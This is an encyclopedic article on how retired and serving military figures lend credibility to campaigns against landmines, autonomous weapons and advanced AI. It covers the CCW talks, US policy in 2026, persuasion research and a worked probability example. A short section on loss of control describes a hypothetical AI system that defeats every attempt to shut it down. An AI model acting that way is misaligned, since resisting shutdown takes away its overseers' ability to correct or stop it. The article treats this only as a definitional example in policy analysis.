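# Military credibility in campaigns to restrict autonomous weapons and advanced AI

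## Weapons campaigns, military necessity and the retired officer

Military credibility is the weight an audience gives to a claim because a serving or former member of the armed forces makes it. Campaigns to ban or restrict weapons have sought it for decades, mostly by recruiting people who have left the forces. In 1996, fifteen retired American generals and admirals signed an open letter to President Clinton supporting a ban on anti-personnel landmines. Campaigners have sought similar support on nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and advanced AI.

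Campaigns seek support from retired officers because governments usually defend a weapon by saying that their forces need it, and most campaigners lack the military credibility to dispute this. A retired general who says that an army can do without a weapon is also making a statement against interest, meaning a claim contrary to what the speaker's profession or loyalties would lead people to expect. This support gives politicians who back the restriction political cover, or protection from the charge that they are weak on defence. Whether it changes policy is disputed, partly because officers' letters often appear when a government is already leaning their way and might have made the same decision without them.

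### Who decides, and why need is the obstacle

A campaign has to persuade someone who has the power to restrict the weapon. A head of government can order the armed forces to give it up, and a defence ministry writes the rules for buying and using it. Legislatures can attach conditions to its funding. A treaty conference can produce an international agreement that, unlike a political declaration, is legally binding, though only on the states that join.

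In the United States, the president and a Senate committee both acted on rules for autonomous weapons within a week in June 2026. On June 5 a presidential memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS. By June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee had added rules to its draft of the annual defense bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the draft would require that human operators be able to supervise these systems, intervene and take manual control. It would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee wanted more autonomous weapons as well as tighter rules, and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

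At every one of these levels, campaigners face the claim that the military needs the weapon. They can document what a weapon does to civilians, but they can rarely show what an army would or would not lose by giving it up, because the ministry holds the war plans, the trial results and the intelligence on enemies. A minister can accept every fact about harm and still refuse to give the weapon up. Officials often call this need military necessity, but in the law of war that phrase covers only the force a commander needs to defeat an enemy, within what the law allows. The underlying factual question is about military utility, or how much a weapon adds to what a force can do, compared with the alternatives it has.

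There is a serious military case for autonomous weapons. CSIS estimates that drones now carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Nearly all of these drones depend on a continuous link to a human operator, and jamming cuts that link. Each strike by a small piloted drone also requires three to six people. A weapon that could find its own target would need no link and fewer people. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth drew on the Ukrainian experience in September 2026 when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon means to establish by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A four-star officer will lead it, so one of the country's most senior serving commanders will be responsible for getting such systems into use.

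John MacBride, a retired lieutenant colonel, has written an open letter answering the argument that militaries need autonomous weapons. It appears on *Military and killer robots*, a Stop Killer Robots campaign page addressed to soldiers and veterans. MacBride grants that the weapons might keep more soldiers alive if the enemy had none, but expects that once one side has them, the other will too. His reply is about military utility, and it works best as an argument for restraint on both sides. A government that expects Russia to build the weapons regardless can accept MacBride's premise and conclude that it should build its own quickly.

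### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The main international forum on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose member states meet in Geneva and can add protocols on particular weapons, as they did for blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts, made up of national delegations, has done much of the work on autonomous weapons. It met for ten days in 2026, in March and from August 31 to September 4, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The chair drafts a text, delegations argue over it, and the group reports to a conference of the member states, which decides what happens next. The Red Cross and campaign groups can submit papers and hold events alongside the meetings, but they have no part in the decision.

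The forum works by consensus, which in practice means that no member state objects. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair read out the group's mandate at the opening of its last session. It was to "formulate by consensus" the elements of an instrument, without prejudging whether that instrument would be a treaty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, opened with the proviso that no part had consensus until every part did.

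The rule gives great weight to a few governments. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states that had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft by August 2026. Of these, 66 were CCW members, roughly half the membership. Russia and the United States were among those opposing any new binding instrument, arguing that existing law is enough, ThePrint reported in March. In September, Türkiye accepted the group's final report only on the understanding that it created no new obligations, and its delegate repeated that the work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, according to the United Nations transcript of the session. The group adopted the report by consensus, according to a later United Nations transcript, and left its future mandate to the CCW's review conference in November.

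A campaign therefore gains little inside the CCW by winning over one more sympathetic government. It has to persuade the governments most attached to the weapon, which have large forces and confident military advice of their own. States that want a ban can also leave the forum and write a treaty among themselves, as they did with the Ottawa treaty, the 1997 convention banning the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel landmines.

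### Autonomous weapons and piloted drones

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have not agreed on an international definition, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, but the American and Geneva texts are similar.

The American definition comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that the June 2026 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update. It covers any weapon that, once switched on, can pick out and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So a weapon sent into a valley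 to hunt any tank of a given type is autonomous, because the operator has not selected a target.

The chair's 2026 wording in Geneva, which Sari (2026) quotes beside the American definition, describes weapons and linked components that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operating the system". In September the chair recorded how the group understood this paragraph. A system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A formation that military personnel have themselves identified counts as a specific group, but a class of objects within which the system chooses does not. This is the American distinction in different words. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had earlier urged states not to weaken or narrow the paragraph, because the rest of the draft depends on it.

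Public debate often runs autonomous weapons together with drones, and two examples help to separate them. In a typical strike in Ukraine a pilot flies the drone over a live link, a second person watches the sensor feeds, and a commander decides whether to attack. The drone selects nothing. Russia's V2U is also a drone, but CSIS describes it as fully autonomous, able in principle to pick out its own target after losing contact with its operators. (How far it really does so is unclear. The same paper states in one place that nobody has fielded complete autonomy of this kind and in another that Russia is already doing it.)

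The other example is the defensive gun that warships have carried for decades, such as the American Phalanx. In automatic mode, it detects an incoming missile and fires at it faster than a crew could. A sailor can switch the gun off, but nobody picks the target. The Department of Defense counts such weapons as autonomous but exempts them from its senior review when they defend ships or bases against incoming objects under an operator's supervision. A campaign to ban "autonomous weapons" therefore has to say whether the ban would cover them. The department's directive does not cover mines, although they go off without a human choosing the victim.

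### Loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an advanced AI system, whether or not it is armed. The ship's gun is autonomous, but its crew can turn it off, so nobody has lost control of it. An unarmed AI system that ran a company's computers and defeated every attempt to shut it down would be a case of loss of control. Much of the concern is about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at essentially all intellectual tasks.

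Military rules address the risk of losing control of advanced AI only marginally. The Pentagon's principles for AI in weapons call for the ability to deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour, which is a smaller-scale version of the same concern. But the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and any autonomous system that is not a weapon.

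### Who speaks for the military

People described as "the military" differ widely in what they know and how freely they can talk about it. Those now in command give serving military advice, the formal position of bodies such as the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. They know the current plans and intelligence. They also have a formal say, since most autonomous weapons need approval from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and two civilian under secretaries before formal development and again before fielding. They are the least free to speak publicly. American chiefs may give Congress a personal view when a committee asks for one, but they do not campaign against their own government's policy.

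Retired generals and admirals have run military planning and budgets, so they can dispute in detail a claim that a weapon is needed. They no longer answer to a minister day to day, though law, custom and business ties can still restrain them. Their knowledge also becomes dated, and a general who retired in 2015 never commanded on a battlefield where drones carried out most of the strikes.

Veterans of other ranks, from privates to colonels, usually know less about national plans but more about combat. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, for example, Ramos (2026) describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, the radio intercepts, the snipers and the machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. Ramos authorised the shot, but it was the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that machines should inform such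 decisions but never make them, at least in close ground combat, and allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

Few civilians could write that account, and it is persuasive about how confusing a battlefield is even with every advantage. It is weaker evidence that a machine would have done worse, since a human made the error and Ramos concedes that AI comparing the sensor feeds might have prevented it. Ramos also claims that more data and computing power will not give AI the judgment it lacks, but that is a claim about computers, and experience leading a platoon does not settle it.

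Wounded veterans can testify to what a weapon does to a body, and officials are unlikely to challenge their authority on that subject. Being wounded does not by itself qualify them to say whether an army could manage without the weapon. Landmines left many wounded veterans who could testify in this way, but loss of control over AI has left none.

Some officers serve on national delegations to treaty talks, where they speak for their government. They know how a draft clause would affect operations, which most diplomats do not, and the Geneva group's mandate expressly called for military expertise alongside legal and technological expertise. Legislators who once served can say what they like, and they also have a vote. Jack Reed, a former Army officer and the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, co-wrote the bill on which the committee based its autonomous weapons rules.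 The committee's text also included much of a bill from Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. Two days after the committee finished, Senator Gallego (2026), a Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the risks to American troops of updating the directive too fast. All three are Democrats facing a Republican administration, which makes it hard to tell how much of their influence comes from their military service, though the committee's Republican majority did accept the text.

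### The forms support takes

The open letter is the easiest form to take part in and the most visible. Signing takes perhaps an hour, and readers tend to judge the letter by its signatories' ranks. MacBride's letter invites veterans and serving members of the forces to sign. Other military figures can publish a counter-letter in reply, and the public then has to choose between senior officers who disagree.

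Testifying before a legislature is riskier for the witness, because members can ask questions that expose what the witness does not know. A court brief is of little use unless a dispute over military technology has become a lawsuit, but it can then matter a great deal. Retired officers who are not parties to the case can file one as "friends of the court" to tell the judge how a ruling would affect the armed forces.

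The other two forms are jobs, and the Belgian officer Lode Dewaegheneire has held both. He served for more than thirty years, first as a helicopter pilot and later as military adviser to Belgium's delegation at the United Nations in Geneva. He then became military adviser to Mines Action Canada, a member of the Stop Killer Robots coalition. A delegation's adviser can shape a government's position before anyone else sees it, but has to defend whatever the government decides. An adviser who moves to a campaign can argue openly for a ban and still knows how the talks work, but has to persuade delegations from the outside.

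## The case that military voices make restrictions possible

Some campaigners believe that governments give up a weapon only after people who have commanded troops say that the troops can manage without it. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation ran its American landmine campaign on that belief. According to Chester's *Influence and Outcome* (1999), a thesis by a US Army officer, the foundation drafted the 1996 open letter to President Clinton and paid to run it as a full page in the New York Times.

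Bobby Muller, the foundation's founder, was a Marine lieutenant leading an assault in Vietnam in 1969 when a bullet severed his spinal cord. In an interview with McKiernan (2019), published as *Bobby Muller*, he recalled that the peace movement had welcomed veterans who spoke against the war because they brought it credibility. He said that a Marine shot while attacking a hill had "maximum credibility", and that his wheelchair put him at the front of every parade and made him the person reporters wanted to talk to.

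Robert Gard, a retired lieutenant general who became the foundation's military adviser, explained in a radio interview why a campaign should look to retired officers (Stanley Foundation, *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, 2000). He argued that an organisation dedicated to winning wars with the fewest friendly deaths will never volunteer to give up a weapon that might save one soldier, even if it is only marginally useful. He compared the Pentagon to the Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff would hardly call publicly for looser pollution limits. Retired officers, he said, can take a broader view of the country's security.

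If Gard is right, the Joint Chiefs would oppose a ban whether or not they needed the weapon, so a president learns little from their opposition. But the chiefs don't always oppose restrictions. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Secretary of State Warren Christopher* (1996), Defense Secretary William Perry said that he and all the chiefs had recommended the president's new landmine policy. It ended the use of long-lived mines outside Korea, except for training, but still allowed self-destructing mines until an international ban took effect.

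### Four claims a soldier can make

Campaigns have asked soldiers to vouch that a weapon adds little military value, harms the army's own troops, breaks the chain of command, or is dishonourable to use.

When a government says it needs a weapon, the most direct answer is that the weapon adds little. The officers who signed the 1996 letter wrote that antipersonnel mines were "not essential", given the other weapons available. Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, had gone further in 1993. *In Its Own Words* (1997), published by Human Rights Watch and the veterans' foundation, quotes him as saying he knew of no case, from Korea to the Gulf War, in which American mines had truly steered an enemy into a killing zone. The government's main argument for keeping mines was the defence of South Korea. Few people outside government could dispute that argument with as much authority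 as James Hollingsworth, who had commanded American forces there from 1973 to 1976, and Human Rights Watch's *Retired Generals Renew Call for Total Antipersonnel Mine Ban* (1997) records that he wanted a ban.

Gard argued that the only legitimate use of mines was to slow down infantry, and that armies had other ways to do this. He cited Perry as having said so. Perry had mentioned tactics, techniques and other weapons, but he was answering a question about technology and tactics that might replace mines. At the same briefing, he said that the plan for defending Seoul required almost a million antipersonnel mines. General Joseph Ralston explained there that an enemy can walk up to an unprotected anti-tank mine and blow it up, so a minefield without antipersonnel mines can be breached quickly. He said that more troops or weapons could make up part of the difference, but at greater risk. The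 two sides therefore agreed that substitutes existed in principle but disagreed about how good they were.

Governments defend mines as protection for their soldiers, so a general who says that mines kill those soldiers directly contradicts that defence. "We kill more Americans with our own mines than we do anyone else," Gray said. The Army's own records partly support him. According to Human Rights Watch, the Army had estimated that 90 percent of the mines and booby traps used against its troops in Vietnam were American-made or contained American parts, and mines and booby traps caused a third of all American casualties there. Much of this material came from captured stockpiles, which supports guarding depots better as well as a ban. This evidence is also less relevant to self-destructing mines. Ralston said that more than 99 percent of these blow up within hours and that the rest go dead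 within 90 days, when the battery runs out. Gard replied that aircraft and artillery scatter them behind enemy lines, where civilians live, and that until they expire they are as indiscriminate as any other mine.

Stop Killer Robots makes a similar claim about autonomous weapons, warning that hacking or malfunction could turn them on friendly troops. Its evidence is weaker, partly because it has no casualty records like those from Vietnam. The campaign cites a 2012 demonstration in which researchers diverted an unmanned aircraft with a fake GPS signal, but fake signals also endanger remotely piloted aircraft.

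The chain-of-command argument applies mainly to autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots argues that in an ordinary attack, responsibility runs from the commander who orders the use of force down to the person who pulls the trigger. But the operator of an autonomous weapon does not decide exactly where, when or against what it uses force. If it hits friendly troops, investigators may be unable to tell whether it malfunctioned or the enemy tampered with it, and it may be unclear who is responsible. Soldiers know best how orders and responsibility work in practice, and they can make this argument while granting that the weapon is effective. The campaign overstates its case when it adds its "understanding" that no commander would want to cede control to such a weapon, since armies laid mines for generations, and mines also kill without a further order.

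Soldiers can object to a weapon on grounds of honour in a way that other critics cannot, by saying that it disgraces their profession. Gard said that most members of the armed forces do not serve in order to kill civilians indiscriminately. John MacBride, a retired lieutenant colonel, writes in a letter published by Stop Killer Robots that a decision to kill should draw on the training, humanity and legal understanding of people in uniform, and that handing it to a machine is "morally, ethically and legally flawed". A ministry cannot refute this kind of objection by citing its war plans. But the objection does not address what the military would lose by giving up the weapon, so a campaign that relies on it alone leaves the argument from military need unanswered.

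### Why audiences believe soldiers

Psychologists usually divide a source's credibility into expertise and trustworthiness, as *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* explains. Expertise is how much the audience thinks the speaker knows, and trustworthiness is whether the audience expects the speaker to report that knowledge honestly. On military need, a peace campaigner seems to lack expertise, while a defence minister has it but also has a policy to defend. A retired general who supports a ban appears to have both expertise and trustworthiness.

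The same paper cites a meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues in which the average effect of a credible source on attitudes was between 0.35 and 0.42 standard deviations, measured right after people received the message. With an effect of that size, about 65 in every 100 people who heard the credible source would be more persuaded than the average person who heard the less credible one. This effect is modest but could matter in a close vote.

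A statement against the speaker's own interest persuades mainly by making the speaker seem trustworthy. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, as Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* recounts. A criminal has no selfish reason to argue for stronger courts, so listeners suppose that he believes what he says and may be right.

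*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment in which Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken worked out the reasoning behind this. Participants read about a small town whose main company was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some participants learned that he had worked with environmental interests, others with industry. The researchers also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

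When the lawyer had an environmental background, participants thought he was sincere but that his knowledge was slanted (what the researchers called knowledge bias). When he addressed environmentalists, participants suspected he was telling the audience what it wanted to hear (reporting bias). In both cases he persuaded fewer people than when he spoke against his background or his audience's wishes. Listeners were more inclined to attribute the speech to the facts when they could not attribute it to his background or audience.

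This fits the campaigners' experience closely. The public may well think a lifelong peace activist is honest but still discount what the activist says about mines, because it assumes activists learn mostly about the harm mines do. People suspect a serving general of following the official line. A retired general who supports a ban has spent a career learning what weapons are good for, and risks annoying former colleagues by speaking. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, a 2025 paper on disputes between scientists, uses a model of trust that adds benevolence to ability and integrity. An officer who talks about protecting soldiers shows benevolence towards the people the audience is most worried about. Some of this advantage probably fades once the officer takes a job with the campaign, as Gard did, because audiences expect a campaign's adviser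 to support it.

These results may not carry over to weapons policy. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken described the town's problem so that participants began with neutral opinions, whereas many legislators already have firm views on defence. According to a theory that Wood cites, a position too far from what people already believe changes their minds little or not at all. The effect also did not appear in a 1968 experiment, where a speaker who said what everyone expected lost a little credibility but persuaded people just as well as a speaker they knew nothing about. More recent survey experiments test military endorsements on voters directly.

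The effect also depends on who is listening and when. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave participants either two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable speaker. Those who expected to discuss the subject later responded to the number of arguments and ignored the speaker's likability, while the others were swayed by likability. Military rank may not work the same way, but if it does, a page of famous names should impress casual newspaper readers more than members of a defence committee, who will want the generals' reasons. Timing matters because people forget where they heard things. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people at first discounted material from untrustworthy sources but came to accept it as they forgot where it came from. A campaign would therefore get the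 most from a general's name shortly before a decision, while people still remember who signed.

### Political cover

Military support can also help a restriction without changing anyone's opinion of the weapon. A president may want to ban mines but hold back because opponents would accuse him of endangering the troops. If well-known generals back the ban, he can answer that they would hardly endanger the troops, and his opponents have to criticise the generals or find another line of attack. For this to work, the president only has to expect that the accusation will do him less damage.

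Clinton stood to benefit from this kind of help. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Retired Military Brass Back Bush* that more than 300 retired admirals and generals had endorsed his opponent in the 1992 campaign and called Clinton unfit to be commander-in-chief. In 1996 he was running against Bob Dole, a wounded veteran of the Second World War. Chester thinks this weighed heavily on the landmine decision, even though Dole had earlier supported restrictions on mines.

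Holly Burkhalter of Physicians for Human Rights said in the Stanley Foundation interview that Clinton had told the campaigner Jody Williams he wanted to sign the treaty. Burkhalter added that he had plenty of military support for a ban but "flinched at the end". A New York Times editorial of June 1997 complained that Clinton and Vice President Gore were giving in to the Joint Chiefs "despite ample political cover". Military support can make it politically safer for a president to back a ban, but it doesn't guarantee that he will.

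Military credibility can also protect a policy that campaigners dislike, because a campaign that recruits a general can't control which policies he will later support. General David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, signed the 1996 letter asking for a ban on all antipersonnel mines. Six weeks later, at the briefing on a policy that kept mines in Korea, Perry asked Jones to stand up so that reporters could see him, and said that Jones supported the approach. When Clinton declined to sign the treaty in 1997, he named Jones as his personal adviser on ending the use of mines, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Will Not Sign Land Mine Ban*.

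### A worked example

A calculation with invented figures shows why one general's endorsement could count for more than many activists'. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 0.30 probability that banning a weapon would weaken the army only a little. Suppose a given retired general would endorse the ban with probability 0.20 if that is true, and 0.05 if the ban would weaken the army a lot.

In 1,000 hypothetical cases like this one, the ban has minor drawbacks in 300, and the general endorses it in 60 of those. It has major drawbacks in the other 700, and the general endorses it in 35 of those. Of the 95 endorsements, 60 are for bans with minor drawbacks, so a senator who hears the general's endorsement should raise the probability that the drawbacks are minor from 0.30 to 60/95, or about 0.63.

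An activist would endorse the ban with probability 0.90 if it gives up little and 0.85 if it gives up a lot. That means 270 endorsements in the cases where it gives up little and 595 in the cases where it gives up a lot, so the senator's belief rises only from 0.30 to 0.31. The activist may be as honest and well informed as the general, but would probably endorse the ban either way. The same reasoning applies to Gard's point about the Pentagon. If the Joint Chiefs would object with probability 0.90 to a ban that gives up little and 0.98 to one that gives up a lot, their objection lowers the senator's belief only from 0.30 to 0.28.

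Now suppose other retired generals publish a counter-letter, and that such a letter is half as likely if the ban's burden is small as if it is large. The letter halves the odds that the burden is small, from 60:35 to 30:35, so the senator's belief that it is small drops from 0.63 to 0.46. That is still higher than at the start, but the senator no longer thinks the burden is probably small.

The result depends heavily on why the general signed. An officer who thinks the weapon dishonourable might endorse a ban while expecting it to weaken the army. If that possibility raises the chance of endorsing such a ban from 0.05 to 0.10, the first endorsement brings the senator's probability that the army does not need the weapon to only 0.46, even with no counter-letter. A moral objection can therefore make a signature weaker evidence that the army does not need the weapon.

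The calculation also treats the general as someone who happened to speak, but campaigns choose whom to ask and print only the names of those who agree. If the senator treated fifteen signatures as independent endorsements, each would multiply the odds by four, and together they would multiply them by about a billion. That is absurd, partly because officers know one another and sign the same text. It is also absurd because a campaign that keeps asking until it has fifteen names will get them whether the ban's drawbacks are small or large, provided there are enough retired officers to ask. On the invented figures, it would need to approach about 75 officers if the drawbacks are small and about 300 if they are large. Even the larger number is realistic, since the 1992 endorsement shows that more than 300 retired admirals and generals were willing to sign a political statement of some kind.

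The senator needs to know how many officers the campaign asked. If the officers decide independently, fifteen signatures from 75 requests are strong evidence that the ban would do little military harm, while fifteen from 300 are strong evidence against that. At about 136 requests, fifteen signatures are not evidence either way and should leave the senator's belief at 0.30. The same test applies to a counter-letter. *Military Leaders Oppose Bill Outlawing Anti-personnel Land* (Kozaryn, 1997) reports that 24 retired four-star generals wrote to Clinton in July 1997 to oppose a moratorium on self-destructing mines. Four stars is the highest rank in the peacetime American forces and few officers reach it, so the organisers had a much smaller pool of possible signatories.

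## The case that they change little or do harm

A letter from retired generals can be good evidence that an army does not need a weapon and still have no effect on what the government does, because officials may already have reached the same conclusion from their own plans and trials. Sceptics explain the successful bans this way. Other critics accept that officers can sway a government, but think recruiting them does a campaign more harm than good.

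### Weapons that armies can do without

According to the utility explanation, states give up weapons that add little to what their forces can do and keep the others. Retired officers are also more willing to endorse bans on such weapons, so endorsements and bans tend to appear together even if neither causes the other.

Military endorsements could appear effective in the historical record even if they changed nothing. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that governments consider banning 100 weapons, 50 of little military value and 50 of great value. Retired officers back bans on 40 of the low-value weapons and 10 of the high-value ones. Governments ban 70 percent of the low-value weapons and 10 percent of the high-value ones, regardless of whether officers back the ban. They therefore ban 29 of the 50 weapons that officers wanted banned and 11 of the other 50. Bans with military backing succeed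 more than twice as often, although the backing made no difference. To measure the effect of an endorsement, a historian would have to compare endorsed and unendorsed bans on weapons of similar military value.

Few scholars think a weapon's utility alone determines whether a ban succeeds. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, reviewed centuries of attempted bans in *Army of None* (2018). He concluded that success depends on how horrible a weapon seems, how useful it seems and how many states have to cooperate.

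Two early bans show the effect of military utility. The 1868 Declaration of St Petersburg outlawed small exploding bullets. Russia's own army had developed such a bullet, and the Russian government proposed the ban, so it did not require overruling the generals. In 1899 the Hague Conference outlawed bombing from the air. According to Prospect, aeroplanes did not exist yet, and the delegates had in mind grenades thrown from balloons. William Crozier, a US Army captain on the American delegation, persuaded the conference to limit the ban to five years. He argued that balloons were too inaccurate to be worth keeping as weapons, but that later aircraft might strike precisely and shorten wars. Several major powers declined to renew the ban in 1907, and Italian airmen dropped bombs on Libya in 1911.

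States that join a treaty do not always give up the weapon it bans. The Soviet Union ran a large secret germ-weapons programme for years after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no system of inspections. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats the convention as a warning for agreements on military AI, which would be similarly hard to verify.

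Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, make the sceptical case about AI in their article *Beyond Belief* (2024). They write that moral objections have "a dismal record" of limiting the development of horrible weapons. They think governments do better at controlling how armies use a weapon once it has spread, especially if both sides in a rivalry have it. Gerras, a retired colonel who served for more than 25 years, brings military credibility to this side of the argument.

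Hill and Gerras expect Russia and China to build AI that makes lethal decisions on its own. Both countries have shrinking working-age populations and could use it to replace soldiers. Their rulers also have reason to fear a coup by their own armies, a threat they would not face from machines. Each country will also worry that the United States might build such AI first. Hill and Gerras do not think that keeping a person in charge of each decision will work, because future battles will move too fast. They quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." They conclude that arms control will probably not stop countries from developing these systems, though it could prevent a costly arms race. They also conclude that the United States needs to have the systems in order to negotiate.

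*Beyond Belief* does not review the history of weapons bans, which is less one-sided than "dismal" suggests. In 1995, for example, CCW members banned lasers designed to blind people before armies had fielded them widely. A defender of the utility explanation could reply that armies gave up little, since they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. That may be right, but if the only evidence that states could do without a weapon is that they gave it up, no ban could count against the explanation.

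The utility explanation must therefore be testable. If it is correct, retired officers would lose when serving chiefs insist that they need a weapon, as happened when Clinton declined to sign the Ottawa landmine treaty in 1997. Bans would also weaken when a threat returns, as happened when Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the same treaty over the danger from Russia.

The prediction about serving chiefs is hard to test because a president may side with them either because he believes the army needs the weapon or because he fears the political backlash from overruling them. The weapon's military usefulness explains his decision only in the first case. In the second, he lacked political cover, and more or better-known retired officers might have changed the result.

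### Price's reply

The political scientist Richard Price offered a different explanation in "Reversing the Gun Sights" (1998), a study of the landmine campaign. Armies had laid antipersonnel mines for most of the century and regarded them as ordinary equipment. Campaigners founded their international coalition in 1992, and by the end of 1997 more than 120 governments had signed a treaty banning the weapon. Mines did not become useless in those five years, so a change in their usefulness is a poor explanation for such a fast change in policy. The end of the Cold War did reduce the need for mines in much of Europe, but Cambodia signed while its army was still fighting the remnants of the Khmer Rouge.

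Price describes how campaigners changed governments' minds about mines. They spread information about the harm, which turned mines into an international issue, and built networks that reached into governments. They also attached the proposed ban to a rule that states already accepted, that soldiers must distinguish between combatants and civilians. Price calls this grafting. Finally, they shifted the burden of proof from critics, who had needed to show that armies could manage without mines, to governments, which now had to show in public that armies could not. A ministry that had never studied the question had little to offer. In Price's account, some leaders came to believe in the ban, while others signed up because they wanted their countries to be seen alongside those that already had.

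Retired officers could have helped shift that burden, because a general who doubts that a weapon is needed makes it harder for a ministry to assert the need without evidence. This is compatible with much of the utility explanation, since mines may have been of little use for decades without any government asking whether to keep them.

Price had also argued, in a 1997 book on chemical weapons, that a weapon's utility depends partly on what people think of it. An army that expects objections to a weapon buys less of it, trains with it less and puts more effort into alternatives. After some years the weapon is less useful to that army. A historian who then finds that its utility is low may be measuring an effect of the stigma.

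Later scholars have broadly agreed that campaigns matter. Rosert and Sauer's *How not to stop the killer robots* cites research showing that humanitarian campaigns can change what states want and secure agreements even against the interests of militarily advanced powers. It also reports that governments almost unanimously credit civil society with getting autonomous weapons onto the UN's agenda. But governments lose little by agreeing to discuss a weapon, so its place on the agenda is weak evidence that they will give it up.

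Keith Krause compared campaigns on security issues from landmines to nuclear weapons in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* (2014), and concluded that the key ingredients included high uncertainty about policy, a chance to reframe the issue, significant resources and strategic partnerships. If uncertainty matters that much, retired officers should have the most influence over weapons whose usefulness is unclear, because a government that is already sure whether it needs a weapon either does not need their help or will not listen.

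Price's account is weakest at explaining why some countries stayed out of the Ottawa treaty. They include the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas, which have large forces, hostile borders or both. The military usefulness of landmines explains their refusal better than the campaign does, though the campaign better explains why a ban came in 1997.

### What recruiting officers can cost

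Some critics think recruiting officers can damage a campaign even if it helps win a vote. The officers who wrote in 1996 that mines were "not essential" left open whether they would support banning a mine that was essential. Crozier's five-year limit on the balloon ban shows the danger of such arguments. He supported the ban because balloons were inaccurate, and that reason would no longer apply once aircraft improved.

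Autonomous weapons are likely to improve, and a campaign that has relied on officers who call them unreliable could lose its case after one good set of test results. Dakota Digital Review's *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* takes up the roboticist Ronald Arkin's 2009 argument that we should ask only that a machine behave better than the average soldier, because human soldiers commit war crimes alarmingly often.

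A moral objection would still stand despite those results. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts who want limits on military robots, has declared it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, the group presents this as a new principle and does not claim that law, philosophy or science could prove it. In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow looked for a firmer basis in just war theory. He found the case that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves weaker than critics had sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban. Neither argument requires military experience, and a campaign that puts its generals forward may leave little room for people who make these arguments.

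A campaign that relies on generals also reinforces the idea that military people are the proper judges of weapons. Considine examines the opposite approach in the thinking behind the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Its supporters hoped that states without the weapons, together with civil society, could change which actors have power over nuclear policy. Stavrianakis (2018), in *Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world*, makes a more radical criticism of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales. Activists celebrated that treaty as a victory for human security, the idea that security policy should protect people as well as states, but Stavrianakis argues that human security is itself a form of militarism. Neither scholar is writing about retired officers, but a critic of military endorsements could use both arguments.

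Campaigners can reply that they are holding governments to the governments' own standards. Philosophers call this immanent critique, and Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, uses the idea to analyse campaign groups' role in the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The law of war has weighed military need against humanity since at least the St Petersburg declaration, so a campaign that ignores need leaves half of the legal argument to its opponents. Calling a weapon both wrong and unnecessary also does not concede that it would be right if it were necessary.

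Some defence writers also deny that ethics and effectiveness conflict. Three authors had complained that "self-important legal and ethical constraints" on autonomous weapons could leave American forces at a decisive disadvantage. A reply in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, called this a false choice between values and operational relevance. But a campaign has limited time with a minister or a reporter, and if a general spends the interview discussing minefields in Korea, the audience may hear nothing about the farmers who step on mines after the war.

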